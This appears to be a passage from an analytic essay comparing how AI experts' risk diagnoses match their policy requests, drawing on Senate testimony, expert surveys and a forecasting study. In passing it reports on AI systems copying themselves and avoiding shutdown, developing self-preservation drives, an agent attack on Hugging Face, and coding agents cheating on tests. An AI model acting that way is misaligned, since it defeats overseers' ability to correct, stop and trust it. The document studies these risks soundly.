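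- Playter (2023), in *Written Statement of Robert Playter*, pointed out that his company's Atlas robot could do a backflip but wouldn't be able to tie shoelaces for years or perhaps decades. Playter, the head of Boston Dynamics, wanted a ban on arming civilian robots and a national robotics strategy.

Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, focused on biological weapons. His company, Gryphon Scientific, had tested language models for AI developers by asking them several dozen questions at least ten times each. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. Older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that if he had run the tests a year earlier, he would probably have concluded that the risk was low because the models didn't understand science. He expected the next generation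 to make fewer mistakes.

Titus (2023), a scientist at the University of Southern California, wanted better measurements before Congress acted. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, he kept asking how much the models added to what people could already find online, and he believed nobody had tested this. Casagrande described one such test, which the RAND Corporation had run with his company. On paper, teams with a language model planned the operational side of an attack better than teams with only the internet, but they did no better on the scientific side. Few teams took part, so the result was preliminary. Both specialists were worried about the same danger, but Casagrande stressed how quickly the models were improving, while Titus stressed that unnecessary restrictions could kill people by delaying new drugs.

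*Statement of Vijay A. Balasubramaniyan* (2023) said the most serious harm could come from deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings and images. Balasubramaniyan's company, Pindrop, sells software that detects them, and he asked for standards and incentives to encourage its use. In *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, Cummings (2023) wrote about systems that repeat the injustices recorded in their data. She wanted auditors to consider the trauma this causes.

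### How often diagnosis and request matched

| Guest | Employer | Main worry | Main request | Government power to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | University of Montreal | Goals nobody can verify | Proof before full training, off-switch, public labs | Yes |
| Bourgon | MIRI | Systems nobody understands | Licensing, chip registry, global agreement | Yes |
| Russell | UC Berkeley | Wrong or unknown objectives | Proof before release | Yes |
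| Kaplan | Anthropic | Models acting against designers' intent | None; describes company policy | No |
| Mądry | OpenAI | Four catastrophic risks, including autonomy | None; describes company policy | No |
| Haven | Data & Society | Present harms | Mandatory testing, option not to use AI | Borderline |
| Cummings | University of Virginia | Injustice in data | Trauma-informed audits | No |
| Casagrande | Gryphon Scientific | Biological misuse | More testing | No |
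| Titus | University of Southern California | Biological misuse, overreaction | Baseline measurements, wider advice | No |
| Balasubramaniyan | Pindrop | Deepfakes | Detection standards and incentives | No |
| Ng | AI Fund | Harmful products, exaggerated fears | Rules for applications, transparency | No |
| Casado | Andreessen Horowitz | Overregulation | No licensing or open-source limits | No |
| Omaar | ITIF | Uncertain claims about general AI | Institute to detect it | No |
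| Playter | Boston Dynamics | Armed robots, foreign competition | Weapons ban, robotics strategy | No |

One would expect people who fear losing control of AI to want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Three of the five guests who named this fear asked for such a power, and none of the other nine clearly did. Predicting each guest's answer from the diagnosis would therefore be right for twelve of the fourteen, only one more than guessing "no" for everyone.

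A fairer test is to calculate how likely all three would be to fall within the group of five by chance. Of the 364 ways to choose three people from fourteen, 10 draw only from the five, which gives a probability of about 2.7%. Haven is hard to classify because she wanted mandatory testing before release but didn't propose that an agency approve each model. Counting her as a "yes" raises the probability of a match at least this good to about 9.5%.

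At this forum, people seldom asked for the power to stop models unless they feared losing control, but not everyone with that fear asked for it. Kaplan and Mądry, the two who didn't, both worked for AI companies, while the three who did worked for universities or a nonprofit. A rule based on both fear and employer fits all fourteen guests. But such a rule is easy to find after seeing the answers, and chance alone would split five people this way one time in ten.

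Senators also chose the guests, so the proportions don't represent experts in general. Nobody at the forum based their argument mainly on AI being unreliable, as Marcus does, and only Bourgon asked Congress to clarify liability. So we can't tell from the forum whether people who think AI is unreliable tend to prefer lawsuits.

According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, attendees saw a clear divide between guests who believed in the existential threat and those who were more skeptical. That divide separates Casado from Bengio but not from Haven, although Casado and Haven disagreed about nearly every rule.

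### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts is closer to a direct test, because it covered both their beliefs and one preference. The experts rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers formed two clusters. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

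| Statement (average agreement) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce general AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

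The statement about existing methods is the closest measure of beliefs about what current AI lacks. Safety researchers were more likely than the others to think nothing essential is missing.

The survey also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Those who answered "never" rated the statement about turning AI off 1.8 on average, while those who wanted it soon rated it 3.4. Beliefs about control and preferences about speed are clearly correlated. But Field didn't ask about liability or compute controls, and someone who wants slower progress could favor either, both or neither.

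Probably only seven safety researchers took part, since all nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh. If one of them had answered 5 instead of 1 to the statement about turning AI off, their average would have been 1.86 instead of 1.29, still well below the academics' average. The bigger problem is that most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which Field also attended, so they may not be typical of the profession.

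Field suggests that some skeptics doubt the danger because they don't know the research. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But other links were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried about AI.

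In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention general AI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever one people read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether long-held views can change, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics would change their diagnosis if they heard the argument.

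### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps people need longer. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics to read, discuss and make forecasts. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

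At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said the discussions weren't what changed their estimates. Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

Disagreement about what AI will be able to do doesn't explain the difference either. Both the worried participants and the skeptics thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI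 to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. One of the strongest was whether an organization such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

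Two groups can learn the same fact and stay far apart. In a made-up example, a skeptic whose estimate is 0.12% sees a 10% chance of a dangerous finding, which would raise the estimate to 0.75%; otherwise it would fall to 0.05%. A worried person at 20% sees a 50% chance of the finding, and would move to 24% with it or 16% without it. If the finding is made, both become more worried, but the gap grows from about 20 percentage points to 23. Otherwise, the gap shrinks to 16.

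The skeptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, but it isn't the same as an AI system copying itself and resisting shutdown.

Some of the disagreement came from general views about history and argument. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this difference may be innocent, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain how it would happen, while skeptics can just point to the past.

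The study measured beliefs about risk but not which policies people wanted. The organizers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree. But the study suggests that a diagnosis depends on assumptions that new information about AI won't easily change.

### One measure, many reasons

The reverse test is whether people who support the same measure share a diagnosis. In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers of the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the signers.

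Almost none of these people had much hope that the pause would happen when they signed, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic scenario the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

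The signatories had other purposes. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to slow down, since a company that slowed down alone could lose to its competitors. Others wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. Their worries included alignment, bad engineering, misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and environmental damage. People who thought AI was badly built signed the same text as people who thought it might pursue the wrong goals.

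Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper as students in an MIT course, and only about a quarter of the people they emailed took part. Even so, their interviews show that a signature says little about a person's diagnosis. The Stochastic Parrots authors' public rejection of a letter they partly agreed with shows this too. People decided whether to sign partly based on whether they thought the letter would draw attention to their own concerns or away from them.

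Agreement was even broader on particular safety practices. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and other organizations to rate 50 practices that companies trying to build general AI might adopt. On average, 85.2% of the 51 who responded agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed. Assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous abilities, and letting outsiders audit models each had 98% support. The least popular practices included telling rival companies about a planned release and avoiding sudden jumps in ability.

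Company employees agreed most, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for people from nonprofits and think tanks and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues found these differences highly significant, but their test pooled all the ratings even though each person supplied dozens, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The consensus is also weaker than it sounds. Schuett and colleagues took some of the practices from what companies were already doing or planning, so employees were partly endorsing their own employers' practices or plans. They asked what companies should do, not what the law should require. They also chose experts in the safety and governance of general AI, which would have excluded many critics of the whole subject.

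Still, people who disagree about danger can have good reason to agree on such measures. Assume that an existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that an audit would remove a tenth of the risk. At the skeptics' final estimate from the forecasting study, the audit would save 0.12% × 8 billion × 0.1, or 960,000 lives in expectation. At the worried group's estimate, it would save 160 million. If audits work that well, they are cheap enough to be worthwhile at either figure.

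A halt that delayed new medicines for decades could divide the two groups. If the delay caused 20 million deaths and the halt removed half the risk, the halt would prevent 4.8 million expected deaths by the skeptics' estimate and 800 million by the worried group's. The skeptics should then oppose it, and the worried group should support it. The diagnosis therefore matters most when people are choosing among interventions with large downsides, which may be why a survey of interventions with relatively small downsides found so little disagreement.

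### Rival explanations

Commercial interest could explain many of the requests to the Senate. Pindrop's chief executive wanted incentives for products like Pindrop's. Casado's firm invests in startups, which he thought licensing would push aside. Kaplan argued that safety research needs the most powerful models, which would give a safety-minded company a reason to build them. Ng, who runs an investment fund, attributed similar motives to his opponents. He wrote that nonprofits have a financial incentive to invent dangers they can raise money to fight, and that individuals gain fame and speaking fees by warning of harm.

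However, commercial interest can explain almost any request. OpenAI might ask for licensing to keep out smaller rivals, or ask for nothing to avoid regulation. People also choose their employers, so a belief may come before the financial interest. This may have been true of Anthropic's founders, since Kaplan wrote that a major reason the company exists is their belief that safety research on frontier models is necessary. Salaries probably explain part of why neither company's representative asked for outside control in 2023, but two people are too few to show how much.

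Academic discipline is a weaker explanation. It may affect which evidence people find convincing, since superforecasters look at how often similar things have happened, and Casagrande and Titus wanted experiments. But Bengio and Ng, both computer scientists known for their work on neural networks, disagreed about nearly everything at the forum. Academics and industry engineers also gave similar answers to most of Field's questions.

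Trust explains these preferences better than the diagnosis does. Bengio and Casado both feared that AI would concentrate power in a few hands, but they wanted different policies, largely because they differ in whom they trust. Casado, who trusts open competition more than he trusts officials, expected large companies to use regulation to entrench themselves, so he wanted open models and few rules. Bengio trusts democratic institutions more than he trusts companies, and he thought that publishing the most capable models would put them beyond anyone's control. He would give the off-switch to a regulator and the most advanced research to public labs, with independent academics and civil society on their boards.

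People also count different harms. Haven asked whose risks get attention and whose safety the rules protect, and her answer included workers, patients and people the police wrongly suspect. Titus counted the people who might die waiting for a drug, and Casado counted startups and the country's lead over China. This explains the difference between Haven and Casado better than any belief about AI's abilities, because the harm she described was already happening with systems that nobody considered powerful. Neither Field's survey nor the forecasting study asked participants about trust in government or whose harms mattered most, so neither can be used to compare these explanations with the diagnosis.

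The preference may come first, with people adopting the diagnosis that supports it. Casado's mistaken claim about opaque models was convenient for someone who wanted no limits on publishing them. Social pressure could have a similar effect. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups would find it highly informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds. This may be sensible, since well-informed peers are a source of evidence, but relying on them could also keep a whole group in the same error.

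Psychologists have seen preferences shape beliefs about climate change. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave Americans information about the problem and varied the proposed remedy. Republicans were more willing to accept the scientific forecast when the remedy relied on the free market than when it relied on government regulation.

Researchers could run the same experiment with AI. They could show all participants the same record of coding agents cheating on tests, tell half that the remedy is a licensing agency and the other half that it is free testing software, and ask how serious the cheating is. If the two groups gave different answers, the remedy would be influencing the diagnosis.
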